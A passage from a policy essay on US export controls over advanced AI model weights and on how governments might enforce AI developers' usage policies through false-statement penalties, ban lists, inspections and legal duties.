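For a few months in 2025, US export law seemed likely to cover the most advanced models directly. A BIS rule released on 13 January 2025, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, put worldwide controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The rule would have made sending these weights to many countries similar to shipping a controlled machine. It did not regulate ordinary questions and answers from a hosted model.

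In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The agency planned to finish the formal rescission by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. In contrast to the rule, the administration's AI Action Plan called for exporting American AI, including models, to allied countries.

More general export rules still apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) restricts exports for certain purposes, including military intelligence, and exporters can need a licence even for ordinary items if they know the items are meant for a restricted use. A developer that sent closed weights to a company on the Entity List would probably need a licence. BIS also has authority over some services that Americans perform for foreign military, intelligence and security services, so a developer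 that knowingly ran a hosted model for such an agency might break the law without shipping anything.

Export controls don't cover the ordinary breaches that usage policies address. A French recruitment firm that lets Claude reject applicants without human review isn't violating US export law, so no American official will visit its office to check. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is likewise its own decision.

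### Giving usage policies state backing

Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A state could also leave developers' policies in place and enforce some of them with particular tools borrowed from export control.

The easiest part of export control to borrow is the penalty for lying. False export paperwork is a crime in the United States. One man convicted in fiscal year 2025 got six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine for a false filing that helped smuggle stolen vehicles. A company that lies to get into Anthropic's cyber programme mainly risks losing access, although fraud law may already cover some lies. A statute could make it an offence to deceive a developer about who you are, or who authorised your work, when applying for a model with looser safeguards on hacking or biology.

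Criminal penalties for false answers would do little to deter an applicant in a country that won't extradite, but they would worry an established firm with something to hide. Critics could fairly object that a private company shouldn't write questions that carry such penalties. The legislature could address that objection by setting the questions itself.

A public list of banned customers would be more powerful because it would stop them from moving to another developer, but it would also be more dangerous. More than one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in early 2026, and a company that a developer listed by mistake could lose access to every major model at once. The state would have to give companies notice, a chance to answer the evidence and an independent appeal. One useful feature of the Unverified List is that a company can get off it by proving who it is. Anthropic's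 fight over its supply chain designation shows how much damage a government list can do when the official in charge has a grievance.

Official inspections would help most in enforcing the human-review rule. Regulators already oversee hospitals and banks, and could ask to see who reviewed a sample of the model's recommendations and how long each review took. A health inspector who read the log for the warfarin tool could spot the clinician who approved 60 doses in ten minutes. The regulator would not need the developer's help, and could penalise that one hospital without shutting down the tool at the other 39. A law would have to require hospitals to keep the log. A new inspectorate covering every business that uses AI would be much harder to staff, given that BIS struggles to visit 1,840 sites a year.

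Legislatures can also order developers to act. California, for example, gives them 96 hours to revoke the licence of a company that disabled its labelling. But a duty that starts when the developer learns of a breach gives it a reason to look less hard, because finding more breaches brings more duties. A fine for failing to detect breaches would fix that but might push developers to cut off innocent customers and read more of everyone's prompts. Customers with confidential data would then have another reason to move to downloadable models, which neither the state nor the developer can monitor.

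The most serious objection to a law backing usage policies is that the government is also a customer, and in the US it has just fought to remove developers' limits on its own use. Such a law would probably exempt the agencies that can do the most harm with a model, and it would give officials influence over what the policies say. Export rules already change with the administration, and the controls on model weights lasted about four months. If a developer relied on BIS to enforce its safety rules, the next administration could prefer weaker rules or punish the developer for keeping stronger ones.

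If governments helped enforce these policies, they would have to leave out the rules that mainly protect the developer's business, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude's answers to train competing models. Governments may have separate reasons to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, but they should pass a law for that.
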